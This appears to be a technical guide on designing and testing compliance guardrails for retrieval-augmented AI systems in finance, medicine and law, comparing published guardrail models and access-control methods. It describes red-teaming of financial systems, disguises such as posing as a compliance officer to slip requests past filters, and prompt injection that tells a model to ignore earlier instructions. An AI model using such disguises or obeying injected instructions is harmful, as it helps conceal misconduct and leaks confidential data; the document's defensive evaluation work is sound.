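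One of the clauses is the bar association's Rule 1.7, on conflicts of interest. Advice on how to attack a contract may be proper for one client but improper if the firm also represents the other side. Neither the question nor the answer would reveal that conflict, so a law firm's policy has to refer to its list of clients and matters.

Allowing information but not recommendations protects users less in medicine than in finance. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for step-by-step instructions for a nutrient enema using a solution made for intravenous use. An answer that described the procedure without recommending it could still lead an untrained person to cause an infection or a dangerous imbalance of salts in the blood. A hospital might instead base its rule on the approved protocol and the reader's role. The system could quote the protocol to clinical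 staff, but it would not supply a dose or procedure missing from the protocol, and it would send questions about departing from the protocol to a pharmacist.

Choi and colleagues kept 13 general categories of harm and made them specific to each field by generating examples from 2,646 technical terms. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Someone asking how to obscure high haircuts may be trying to mislead others about what the assets are worth. Reviewers and guardrail models could easily miss this without a definition of the term, so a policy for a technical field should come with a glossary.

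### A rule for the loan agreement

For the investment firm's system, the rule on advice could read as follows:

> The system may state what a loan agreement and its amendments permit, require or prohibit, and must cite the clause and the version in force. It must not recommend buying, selling or holding a security or loan, forecast a price, or describe a term in a way that favors a trade. Before using a nonpublic document, it must confirm that this user may receive the information for this purpose. Reviewers must read the answer together with the question.

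The rules allow stating terms because ESMA treats terms and conditions as information. The ban on recommendations and forecasts is based on the Bloomberg category of impartiality and ESMA's point about implicit suggestions. The rules include a condition on non-public documents because an undisclosed dividend suspension could be material non-public information.

The ban on recommendations is partly a choice about this product. The analyst works for the firm and isn't its client, so the European definition of advice may not apply to the answer. A buy-side firm could reasonably allow recommendations in a different system. But an analyst might paste an answer into a message to a client, and a system that has read only a loan agreement has a poor basis for recommending a trade.

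For each case, the firm then has to choose whether the system answers in full, answers only the permitted part, blocks the request, or escalates it to a person with the authority to decide. The table shows how the rule applies to some borderline cases.

| Question or situation | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Can the company pay a dividend this year?" | Answer | The question is about what the contract permits |
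| "If the company broke its debt limit, could lenders demand repayment?" | Answer | This is a business hypothetical; the answer should state the assumption |
| "Which payments to shareholders does the suspension still allow?" | Answer | The user wants to know the limits of the contract |
| "Can it pay a dividend, and should we buy the shares?" | Limit | The system answers the first part and states that it doesn't recommend trades |
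| "Which of these five borrowers has the best terms for shareholders?" | Limit | The system sets out the terms side by side without ranking them, because a ranking could favor an investment |
| "How could the company pay shareholders without the lenders noticing?" | Block | The user is asking for help to conceal a breach |
| The only copy of the amendment is in another team's confidential deal folder | Escalate, without revealing that the amendment exists | Even confirming the suspension could disclose MNPI |
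| "How far will the shares fall when they announce the suspension?" | Escalate | The user wants a forecast and may already hold MNPI |

Two of these cases depend on facts outside the conversation. A guardrail model can't determine from the wording alone whether an amendment is public, whether this analyst may see it, or which version is in force, so the system has to store that information with the document.

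### Vague categories, disagreement and systemic risk

Written categories are often less precise than they look. Gehrmann and colleagues found that frameworks use the same name, such as "discrimination" or "personally identifiable information", for quite different content. A firm that buys a guardrail because it covers a category may find that the vendor meant something else. Their own examples of misconduct include a doubtful case, an answer saying that two penny stocks (very cheap shares) are open to manipulation because few people trade them and oversight is limited. That answer could help a manipulator or warn an investor. A definition can't easily separate the two, so each category needs examples of acceptable content as well as violations.

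Experts disagree even when they have detailed instructions. Dou and colleagues' three experts initially agreed on 86.9% of labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 of the 1,050 examples because they still couldn't agree. Hui and colleagues kept a request only if all three experts considered it a violation. Of about 1,000 candidates per field, 911 remained in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Hui and colleagues attribute the lower numbers in law and medicine to ethical edge cases.

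Discarding disputed examples makes a test set cleaner but removes the cases where a firm most needs guidance. A bank still has to handle such questions when employees ask them. Before the policy takes effect, a firm can have two or three reviewers label the same sample of real questions. The person responsible for the rule can then decide the disputed cases and add them to the policy as examples. If reviewers keep disagreeing about one category, its wording probably needs work before anyone trains a guardrail model on it.

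Some risks don't appear in any single answer. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their categories cover only what is apparent from the content. If many firms rely on a model that slightly favors certain securities, their combined trades could destabilize a market, even if every answer complies with every firm's policy. A firm could check its own system for this bias by comparing how the system describes different companies across thousands of answers, but it couldn't tell from those answers whether its competitors' systems have the same bias.

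## Building a guardrail model that enforces the rules

Many RAG systems enforce their written policy with a guardrail model, which classifies each question and answer as allowed or not. Several companies publish such models for free, so the cheapest plan is to download one and add the firm's own categories to the model's instructions. Gehrmann and colleagues tried this with their policy for financial services, and it worked badly.

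### Testing general-purpose guardrail models on financial questions

Their data came from four red-teaming events. Testers with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked several systems that answer financial questions from news and company filings. Trained annotators, usually three or more per item, then labeled the results by majority vote. This produced the 10,400 red-team questions, along with 7,340 answers, 772 of which broke the policy. The team measured false alarms on the 649 ordinary business questions.

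The team tested four language models: Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 from Meta, AEGIS from NVIDIA and ShieldGemma from Google. Their developers had trained them further on subjects such as violence, hate and crime. Each model's prompt lists the forbidden categories, so in principle a firm can add one by editing the prompt. The team ran each model with its default categories and again with an expanded prompt. The expanded prompt defined financial impartiality, financial misconduct, confidential disclosure and counterfactual narrative, and covered personal data and inappropriate language for models that lacked those categories.

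| Guardrail model and prompt | Precision, questions | Recall, questions | Precision, answers | Recall, answers | False positive rate, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 95% | 7% | 25% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 97% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 91% | 22% | 47% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 89% | 23% | 39% | 13% | 5.2% |
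| AEGIS, default | 88% | 17% | 32% | 11% | 0.5% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 88% | 22% | 30% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 92% | 10% | 37% | 2% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 79% | 35% | 18% | 25% | 32.8% |

By default, the best of the four caught 22% of the violating questions and 12% of the violating answers. Adding definitions hardly helped. Llama Guard caught fewer violations than before. Llama Guard 3 caught one more violation in every hundred, but its false positive rate on ordinary questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. ShieldGemma improved most, catching 35% of violating questions, but it also flagged about a third of ordinary ones.

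All of the models did worse on answers, which tend to be long and nuanced, than on questions. Precision on questions was high, but more than half of the red-team questions were violations, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

Almost every model failed to flag the simple question "Should I buy SPY today?", which is about a fund that tracks the US stock market. ShieldGemma with the expanded prompt caught 73% of the financial impartiality questions, while the other setups caught between 0% and 35%. No model flagged a question about which documents would explain how to keep environmental and social violations out of a quarterly disclosure.

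The models also struggled with subjects that their developers had trained them on. Developers often summarize a guardrail's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On their own developers' test sets, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.94, ShieldGemma 0.83 and AEGIS 0.76. On the Bloomberg category for violence, weapons, drugs and similar subjects, their scores were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58, respectively. A developer's published score is therefore a poor guide to performance on a bank's own questions.

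Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the expanded prompts failed because training had tied each model to its original categories. A model that has learned to recognize violence from thousands of examples may keep flagging violence regardless of what the prompt lists. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may follow an unfamiliar policy better, but a firm should test that before relying on it.

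### What these rates would mean in daily use

Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions, 100 of which break the rules. The next table applies the measured rates to them.

| Guardrail model and prompt | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable questions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, default | 22 | 78 | about 20 | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 23 | 77 | about 515 | 4% |
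| ShieldGemma, expanded | 35 | 65 | about 3,250 | 1% |

ShieldGemma's precision was 79% on the red-team questions, but here only about one in 94 of its flags is a real violation. Employees would soon look for ways around a system that blocked a third of their work. Llama Guard 3 with its default prompt is tolerable to use, but it misses 78 of the 100 violations.

These figures are rough. Llama Guard 3 flagged just one of 649 questions, or 0.2%, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. It would then flag about 85 acceptable questions instead of 20. Recall could also differ, because the red-team testers were trying to break the systems, unlike most employees.

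### Four ways to apply a policy

Fixed rules are the simplest alternative. A rule might flag any answer containing a number formatted like a passport number, or block requests about companies on a restricted list. Rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same result for the same input. However, *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are hard to scale across applications and often miss violations that depend on context. A rule that looks for "buy" would miss "is now a good time to get in?" and might block a question about a share buyback.

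A firm can also give the policy to a general-purpose language model and ask whether a text violates it. The firm doesn't have to train the model, and it can change the policy by editing its wording. The result depends heavily on the model. When Dou and colleagues gave their Chinese financial policy to a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, it scored an F1 of 17 out of 100 on questions, while one with 397 billion parameters scored 79. Larger models cost more and take longer, and the user waits for two checks, one before the base model starts and another before the answer appears.

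A third option is a reasoning model built for this task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that take a policy and a text and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labeled examples. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models classify text using the firm's own categories, definitions and thresholds. The firm can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, as OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, which gives it some control over the delay.

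OpenAI recommends this approach when a risk is new, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when there are few examples to train on. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

The last option is to train a small classifier on examples of the firm's policy. Most of the cost is in creating and labeling the examples at the start. After that, each check is quick and cheap, but the firm has to create new examples and retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

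| Method | Cost | Delay | How to update it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Very low | Almost none | Edit the rule | Misses rephrased requests and blocks harmless ones that share words |
| General model with the policy in its prompt | One model call per check | Grows with the size of the model | Edit the policy and test again | Small models apply an unfamiliar policy badly |
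| Reasoning model that reads the policy | High for each check | Usually the longest | Edit the policy and test again | Hard to run on everything |
| Small trained classifier | High at first, then low | Short | Make new examples and retrain | Covers only what its training examples covered |

The methods work well together. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find related content, and the reasoning model reviews only that content. Suppose, with invented rates, that a fast classifier passes on 95 of the 100 violations and 10% of the 9,900 acceptable questions. The reasoning model then reviews 1,085 questions instead of 10,000. If it confirms 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the firm catches about 86 violations and blocks about 50 acceptable questions. In practice, the reasoning model would probably wrongly flag more than 5%,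 because the acceptable questions that reach it are the ones that look suspicious. It also can't catch the five violations that the classifier missed.

OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running the reasoning model while the user receives the answer, and intervening if the model finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a clumsy product description, but it would be a mistake for MNPI, because the firm can't undo a disclosure once an analyst has read it.

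### Newer models that accept custom policies

Some recent guardrail models try to combine the speed of a classifier with a policy that the firm can change. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) produces the risk category as its first token, so software can act before the model writes anything else. The model can then write an explanation if someone wants one. Since the first step yields a probability for every category, a firm can set a separate threshold for each. For instance, it could flag a possible leak of confidential information at 20% but rude language only at 80%. The model also accepts a custom policy in its prompt.

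*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify which categories to check and how sensitive the check should be, without retraining. A bank with several RAG systems could run one guardrail model for all of them and turn off the advice category for its wealth managers. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges long policies as a tree. Its model finds the branch that applies to the case, then classifies the text under it, which takes 240 milliseconds on average. A firm could use separate branches for different countries or products.

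These features make a policy easier to change, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow it. The four older models also accepted new categories in their prompts. Before adopting a newer one, a firm should test it on rules that are unlikely to have been in its training, such as a rule that distinguishes stating a loan covenant from describing it in a way that favors a trade.

### Describing what the system is for

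A policy can also describe the questions that a system is meant to answer. Pal and colleagues, who work at Uber, built a guardrail with such a policy for customer-facing AI agents. They found that a list of permitted requests is often too strict on its own, because nobody can think of every legitimate question, while a list of forbidden requests has to anticipate every kind of misuse. They therefore combined the two lists and resolved any overlaps, so that each type of request falls under one rule.

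To write the first list, they had a language model read the agent's code, instructions and tools and infer what users were supposed to ask. They then ran the guardrail in shadow mode, where it judges real traffic but blocks nothing, and added legitimate requests the list had missed. On their own benchmark, accuracy rose from 85.7% with a generic guardrail to 95.9%. The share of off-topic requests detected rose from 57.3% to 93.5%, and the rate at which the system approved something it should have blocked fell from 25.0% to 4.7%.

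This should suit the loan-agreement system, which has a narrow purpose. It is easier to define "questions about what a loan agreement permits, requires or prohibits" than to define every improper question an analyst might ask. But some of the most damaging violations are on topic. A question about whether a company can pay a dividend fits the system's purpose, even when the answer depends on an amendment the analyst must not know about.

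### How FinGuard learns from regulations

Dou and colleagues trained a small classifier, FinGuard, on the policy they had derived from Chinese regulations. Their main difficulty was a lack of examples, because regulations state limits in abstract terms and don't show what a forbidden question to a chatbot looks like. The team therefore generated the examples with language models.

They began by generating questions that violate the rules. For each of the 35 subcategories, they chose 10 keywords by hand, then expanded the full set to 4,722, covering things like forged materials and industry slang. A large Qwen model wrote three questions around each keyword, 13,980 in all. These were too blunt, so the model rewrote each one three times using one to three of eight disguises, such as having the user pose as a compliance officer or presenting the request as an attempt to make a workflow more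 efficient. The blunt and disguised questions together came to 55,920.

Acceptable rewrites of these questions added another 55,920, so a classifier couldn't score well just by flagging any mention of money laundering.

The team sent the questions to a range of language models, including four with their safety training removed, so the roughly 1.46 million answers ranged from refusals to full cooperation. Several Qwen models labeled each answer by majority vote. These labels had an F1 above 0.95 when compared with human labels on 50 examples, a small sample for so many answers.

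The team then used supervised training to teach Qwen3-8B to reproduce the labels. This is the same model that scored 17 with only the policy in its prompt. The training set had 495,590 examples, half of them violations. The model receives the policy and the question, plus the answer when it is checking an answer. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names any subcategories violated.

### Self-play and its two rewards

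A fixed training set stops being useful once a model handles most of it correctly, so Dou and colleagues added a self-play stage in which one model plays two roles. The Generator receives a subcategory and an intended label, safe or unsafe, and writes a matching question. The Guard then classifies the question eight times, and its answers can vary because the model samples its words at random.

Each of the Guard's verdicts earns a reward:

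- 1 if the verdict matches the intended label
- 0 if it doesn't
- −0.5 if the output isn't in the required format

The Generator's reward depends on s, the share of the Guard's verdicts that match the intended label:

R = exp(−(s − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), for 0 < s < 1

σ controls how quickly the reward falls as s moves away from 0.5, and the team set it to 0.25. If four of the eight verdicts match, s is 0.5 and the Generator receives the maximum reward of 1. With six matches it receives about 0.61, and with seven about 0.32. The team discards questions where all eight verdicts match, because they are too easy, and questions where none match, because the Generator may have written something that doesn't fit its label. The Generator thus learns to write questions that are hard for the Guard, and the Guard trains on them.

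The weak point is that no expert or independent model checks the intended label. If the Generator is meant to write a violation but produces a borderline acceptable question, the Guard is still rewarded for calling it unsafe. Discarding questions whose verdicts never match the intended label removes the clearest errors, but an ambiguous question tends to split the verdicts, and an even split earns the Generator the highest reward. Self-play may therefore push the Guard toward the Generator's labels on borderline cases, where a compliance officer's judgment is most valuable.

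The team used self-play only for questions, because they had no reliable way to label new answers automatically.

### FinGuard's results

Dou and colleagues tested FinGuard on 1,020 question-answer pairs that financial experts had reviewed. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and includes a calculated row for a guardrail that flags everything.

| Guardrail | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 84.35 | 47.19 |
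| Qwen3-8B with the policy in its prompt | 16.69 | 22.91 |
| GPT-5.1 with the policy in its prompt | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3.5-397B with the policy in its prompt | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.16 | 19.42 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| FinGuard before self-play | 84.13 | 84.71 |
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |

FinGuard scored highest on both tasks despite being far smaller than the general-purpose models. Dou and colleagues emphasize its lead over Qwen3.5-397B, 90.23 to 78.68 on questions and 85.43 to 64.08 on answers. But its closest competitor on answers was Qwen3Guard, a general safety model, which trailed by about 12 points in its strict setting. Qwen3Guard ran with its own standard prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with the financial policy. Switching to the strict setting alone raised its score on answers from 19 to 73,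 so a firm should try different thresholds before concluding that an existing guardrail is useless.

FinGuard's result on questions looks weaker when compared with flagging every question as a violation (first row), which would score 84.35 because 72.9% of the test questions are violations. That score is higher than every competing model's and slightly higher than FinGuard's before self-play. FinGuard's final score is only about six points higher. Only 30.9% of the answers are violations, so flagging every answer scores 47.19, and FinGuard's 85.43 is much better evidence that it can distinguish violations from non-violations.

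F1 also doesn't show how many acceptable questions FinGuard flags. With 744 violating questions and 276 acceptable ones, a score of 90.23 could mean that it caught 82% of the violations with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them and flagged 58% of the acceptable questions. The same calculation for answers gives a false positive rate of at most about 15%. A bank would need the actual rates on its own questions before using the model to block anything.

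The test also resembles the training data because both came from the same pipeline, with the same keywords, disguises and question-writing model. The team held out question-and-answer pairs, so a test question could closely match one in training, such as another disguised version of the same request. The experts confirmed or corrected labels that the pipeline had already assigned, and people tend to accept a suggested label more often than they would choose it themselves.

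To see whether FinGuard could learn a new policy, the team collected 10 policy documents from other sources and ran self-play on rules extracted from them. Three experts wrote 100 test questions by hand, so the test did not come from the same pipeline as the training data. F1 rose from 68.42 to 93.62. All 100 questions were violations, so these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 before self-play and 88 after. The gain is useful and required no human-labeled training examples, but a guardrail that flagged every question would have scored 100 on this test.

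FinGuard's F1 on questions ranged from 82 for corruption to 96 for data security, where the rules are more procedural. In one example, a user asked to reduce the sensitivity of fraud checks for certain partners and added that they weren't trying to bypass compliance. Three other models accepted the request, but FinGuard flagged it as an internal control failure.

A firm would probably want to run FinGuard alongside a general guardrail. On public tests of ordinary harmful content, FinGuard averaged 81 on questions and 82 on answers, slightly better than the model it started from but below Qwen3Guard's 87 on both. Its financial compliance tests were only in Chinese, so its accuracy on financial questions in English is unknown. The team also didn't test it against general-purpose attacks.

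### What the classifier can't judge

FinGuard checks an answer without receiving the documents that the retriever selected. It can detect that a response explains how to hide a payment from a regulator, but it can't determine whether a figure came from a public filing or a confidential memo. The wrong answer in the loan example would also pass, because "Yes, section 7.2 permits dividends" breaks no rule about advice or misconduct.

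Adding retrieved passages to the guardrail's input can turn correct verdicts into incorrect ones. It is probably better to pass on the facts stored with each document, such as whether the user may read it, than the passages themselves. Fixed rules can act on those facts without a language model.

### ExpGuard and technical language

Choi and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, trained a guardrail called ExpGuard for finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms, and GPT-4o wrote harmful questions about each one, using the term's Wikipedia summary as background. They also included harmless questions about the same subjects. An older Mistral model, which readily complied with harmful requests, wrote the harmful answers, and a newer Gemma model wrote refusals.

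Three language models from different companies then labeled each example. The team kept an example only if at least two of them chose the same category, so it discarded a question that all three considered unsafe if each chose a different category. About a third of the 56,653 training examples came from the three specialist fields. The rest were general and included real conversations with chatbots.

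On 2,275 test examples, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3 on questions and 92.7 on answers. Its closest competitors were WildGuard, a general-purpose guardrail, which scored 84.4 on questions, and a strict version of AEGIS, which scored 87.2 on answers. Choi and colleagues highlight a 15-point lead over WildGuard on answers, but ExpGuard's lead over AEGIS there is about 5.5 points.

ExpGuard also reports error rates, which Dou and colleagues do not. The model missed 10.5% of violations in both questions and answers. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of acceptable questions and 6.8% of acceptable answers. If those rates held for the 10,000 questions in the earlier example, it would catch about 90 violations and wrongly flag about 240 questions. With the threshold raised until the false positive rate falls to 1%, it would still catch about 86 violations and wrongly flag only about 100 questions. That is a good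 tradeoff for most firms, but they couldn't identify it from F1 alone.

The next table shows recall at that stricter threshold.

| Field | ExpGuard, questions | WildGuard, questions | ExpGuard, answers | WildGuard, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.5% | 66.8% | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Medicine | 83.7% | 59.3% | 42.7% | 47.7% |
| Law | 88.5% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 71.2% |

ExpGuard is clearly better at screening questions. When screening answers, it leads in finance but falls behind WildGuard in medicine and law, even though ExpGuard's overall F1 is higher in those two domains. A hospital that could accept blocking at most 1% of good answers would miss more than half of the bad ones with either model.

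The specialist training data helped much more with questions than with answers. Retraining without it lowered F1 from 93.3 to 85.3 on questions but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on answers. A harmful answer usually spells out what to do, so a general guardrail may detect it without training on the technical terms. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters still scored 89.6 on questions and matched the full model on answers.

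ExpGuard's test has the same weakness as FinGuard's, because most of its content is synthetic and comes from the same process as the training data. Experts checked only the financial part, and they were co-authors with banking experience. Llama Guard 3 caught about 60% of the violating financial questions in this test but only 22% in the Bloomberg data, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of test matters. The two tests cover different violations, and questions that people wrote to attack a real system may also be harder to detect. ExpGuard will therefore probably do worse on a firm's own traffic than the published scores suggest.

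### Fence and real questions from a bank

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested guardrails on real questions from two systems at JPMorgan Chase. They trained a separate guardrail for each system using Gemma-3-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. One system searches financial reports, and its guardrail detects prompt injection, meaning attempts to override a system's instructions. The other answers common questions about a cash management product, and its guardrail detects off-topic questions.

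Each system's logs had plenty of harmless questions but few violations, so the team generated synthetic ones. A language model called the Generator receives some real harmless questions and a definition of what the guardrail should block, then writes violating questions. A second model, the Discriminator, receives one real question and one synthetic question, tries to identify which is real, and explains its choice. A third model, the Optimizer, uses these explanations to revise the Generator's instructions so that the next batch looks more like what real users would type.

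This loop addresses a problem with the training data, in which all of the harmless examples are real and all of the violations are synthetic. A classifier could score well in training by learning to recognize synthetic text, then fail on real violations. To check for this, the team used only real questions, labeled by people, in the final tests.

The prompt injection test had 467 safe and 114 unsafe questions. Fence reached a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with the rule in its prompt. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe questions, so a model can't score well by always giving the same verdict. Training on violations from a single pass through the Generator gave 0.86, so the loop helped, but single-pass synthetic data was enough to beat GPT-5.2.

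The off-topic guardrail did much worse. It had a macro F1 of 0.66, better than GPT-5.2's 0.45, but classified only 76% of the questions correctly. Since 154 of the 200 test questions were safe, a guardrail that never flagged anything would have been right 77% of the time. The published scores imply that Fence caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 safe ones. A bank could use it to flag questions that may be outside the system's scope, but shouldn't use it to block them.

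Teaching a model the boundary of a topic may be harder than teaching it to detect an attack. Prompt injections tend to have recognizable features, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions. An off-topic question can be an ordinary banking question about a different product, and 250 synthetic examples may not be enough to teach the difference.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 may also understate what a large model can do. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompts, which the team considered fairer than writing them by hand, but a compliance expert who revised the policy after each round of mistakes might have done better. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, either. The results are good evidence that a very small model can enforce one narrow rule well, but weaker evidence that training is always better than a carefully written policy.

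### Building one for the loan-agreement system

The investment firm has few known violations, and its policy will probably change in the first months, so a reasonable start is a model that reads the policy at run time. The model can check each question on its own and each answer together with its question. Fixed rules can handle document permissions. While the model runs in shadow mode, compliance staff can label what it flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't. Without that sample, the firm would find the false alarms but not the violations the model missed.

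The labeled questions can later seed the training data for a small classifier. For each rule, a language model can write violations in the style of the real questions, and acceptable questions that use similar words. "Can the company pay a dividend this year?" could be paired with "Will the shares fall if it can't pay a dividend this year?" The firm should set aside some real questions before generating anything, and keep every rewrite of those questions out of the training data.

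The firm can then decide what share of acceptable questions it is willing to interrupt, set the threshold to match, and measure how many violations the classifier catches. ExpGuard's results suggest that questions and answers probably need different thresholds, and different categories probably do too. A borderline forecast can go to the slower model for a second check, but the system should stop a likely disclosure of MNPI immediately.

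When the policy changes, the classifier will keep enforcing the old version until someone retrains it. The model that reads the policy can enforce the new version in the meantime, because its instructions can change the same day. OpenAI does something similar when it launches a new model. It starts with a strict policy and uses a lot of computing for safety checks, then adjusts the policy as it learns which risks occur in practice.

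## Controlling the document collection and who can retrieve from it

A guardrail model can't determine some facts from an answer's wording, such as which version of a document is in force and who may see it. These facts have to come from the document collection. The firm records them when it adds a document, and software applies them before the base model receives any text.

### From admission to deletion

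Someone has to decide whether a document belongs in the collection. For the loan amendment, that could be the lawyer who handles the borrower. A colleague could then confirm that the file is the signed contract and not a draft. The table shows what they should record.

| Record | Entry for the loan amendment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The lawyer who handles this borrower | Someone has to correct mistakes and answer questions |
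| Approval | The colleague's name and the date of the check | A draft can look just like the signed contract |
| Source | The bank that administers the loan | A copy forwarded by email may be incomplete or altered |
| Effective dates | From signing until the end of next year | The suspension is temporary |
| Version | First amendment; suspends section 7.2 | The retriever can't infer this link from similar wording |
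| Jurisdiction | New York law | The same term can have a different effect elsewhere |
| Confidentiality label | Deal team only, until the company announces the change | The suspension may be MNPI |
| Retirement | Review when the borrower repays the loan | Old contracts otherwise keep appearing in searches |

The firm also has to control who can change the collection afterward. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, recommends that most users have no write access to the files a system draws on. In one of Shen's hypothetical cases, an employee on a trading desk removes embarrassing customer complaints before the bank's internal auditors ask about them. Every remaining file is genuine, but the system's summary misleads the auditors. Shen suggests that a second team member review the data behind any answer the firm uses formally.

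Retirement and deletion need different treatment. A retired contract should disappear from ordinary searches but remain available for questions about the past. Deletion should remove the file, its chunks and their vectors, but a database may only mark the vectors as deleted and leave them in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defenses, describes research in which an attacker with access to such an index could partly reconstruct the text until someone rebuilt it.

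### A superseded clause with an accurate citation

Even if the collection contains both the original contract and its amendment, the retriever may return only the original. Section 7.2 of the original says that the borrower may make restricted payments, which closely matches a question about dividends. The amendment might say only that "Section 7.2 shall not apply" for a certain period, so the retriever can miss it, and the system then cites a real clause in support of a wrong answer.

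*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such confusion occurs, using 869 questions about software manuals and 547 about five amended UK laws. Most of the questions required the system to distinguish between versions. With GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary RAG answered 40.5% of the software questions correctly. A simple filter that identified the version a question concerned and searched only that version raised this to 85.5%. The full system, which also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences, reached 94.4%. On the UK laws, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 74.8%.

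The gain on everyday questions would be smaller, because many of them don't depend on the version. In the legal result, one answer in four was still wrong, so a system with a version filter still needs later checks. Still, most of the improvement came from a filter that many firms could build with an ordinary database.

Loan agreements need a slightly different filter. The UK test used the complete text of each law as it stood on a given date, but a loan amendment often contains only the changes. A filter that kept only the newest file would discard the original agreement, which still governs everything the amendment didn't change. The firm could have a lawyer prepare a consolidated text for each period, or it could link the amendment to section 7.2 and have the software fetch both whenever a search finds either one.

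The dates should then apply to clauses rather than whole documents. If a clause takes effect on date s and ends on date e, a question about date t should retrieve it only when:

s ≤ t < e

Section 7.2 needs two such periods, one before the suspension and one after it. The system then retrieves the suspension for a question about this year, which falls between the two periods, and the original permission for a question about a dividend in three years. If the analyst doesn't give a date, the system can assume today's and state that assumption in the answer.

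No filter can retrieve an amendment that was never added to the collection. When Stuhlmann and colleagues removed versions until only 26% remained, the system's success rate at naming the exact version in which a change occurred fell from 82.2% to 19.6%, although it usually still placed the change between the correct remaining versions. Checking amendment numbers is a simple way to find missing documents. If a collection holds a company's fourth and sixth amendments but not the fifth, software can report the gap to the document's owner.

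### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply permissions after searching the whole collection, by discarding passages the user may not read, or before searching, by limiting the search to permitted passages.

Filtering afterward can leave too little to answer from. Suppose the software needs k passages and fetches α times as many to allow for discards. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the condition under which it comes up short, where h is the share of fetched passages that the user may not read:

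h > 1 − 1/α

If the system needs five passages and fetches 20, the ratio α is 4, and the system will have too few passages if the user isn't allowed to see more than 75% of those fetched. This could easily happen when an analyst asks about a company that another team is secretly helping to sell, because that team's files may be the closest matches.

*CHSR-RRF* (2026), a study of RAG for schools, shows the difference between filtering before and after retrieval. About 76% of unfiltered results fell outside the permitted part of the curriculum, so filtering them afterward left almost nothing. Filtering first filled every result slot with permitted material. But in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), the two methods found the same permitted evidence. That test fetched 20 items and had only eight distracting ones, so filtering afterward always left enough permitted items.

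Late filtering may also be less secure. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which systems that retrieved text before checking permissions exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. In two other studies, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leakage between clients. But the late filter in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* let no forbidden item reach the model, so the order alone doesn't determine whether text leaks. That probably depends on whether the text can reach a reranker, a cache or the model before the check runs.

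A late check has the advantage that it can use current permissions, while the copy in a search index may be out of date. If a banker leaves a deal team at noon, an index that updates overnight would still give them the team's files that afternoon. It is therefore safest to filter before the search and check the selected passages again before the model receives them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defenses, describes newer systems that add this second check.

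### Who writes the permissions

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that decides whether a user may receive a document. The user must have an active role that is valid in the current setting and listed on the document's label. For sensitive documents, the user must also be assigned to the patient concerned, so a doctor at a clinic can't read every patient's chart. The gate does not process the user's question, so the wording can't change the decision.

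Researchers tested the access gate on all 2,520 combinations of 24 people and 105 documents at a fictional clinic. Every decision matched the written policy, as it should with ordinary software. They then replaced the human-written labels with labels from six language models, one of them in two configurations. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles to only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate allowed access that the policy prohibited in 9 to 64 combinations, depending on the labels used.

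Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the comparison relied on one person's labels. But the models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the same labeling request five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

A document's content doesn't determine who should read it. A merger memo may describe the transaction fully without naming the bankers compliance has cleared for the deal. A language model can reasonably suggest that a file is a loan amendment with confidential terms, but a person with authority should decide who can read it.

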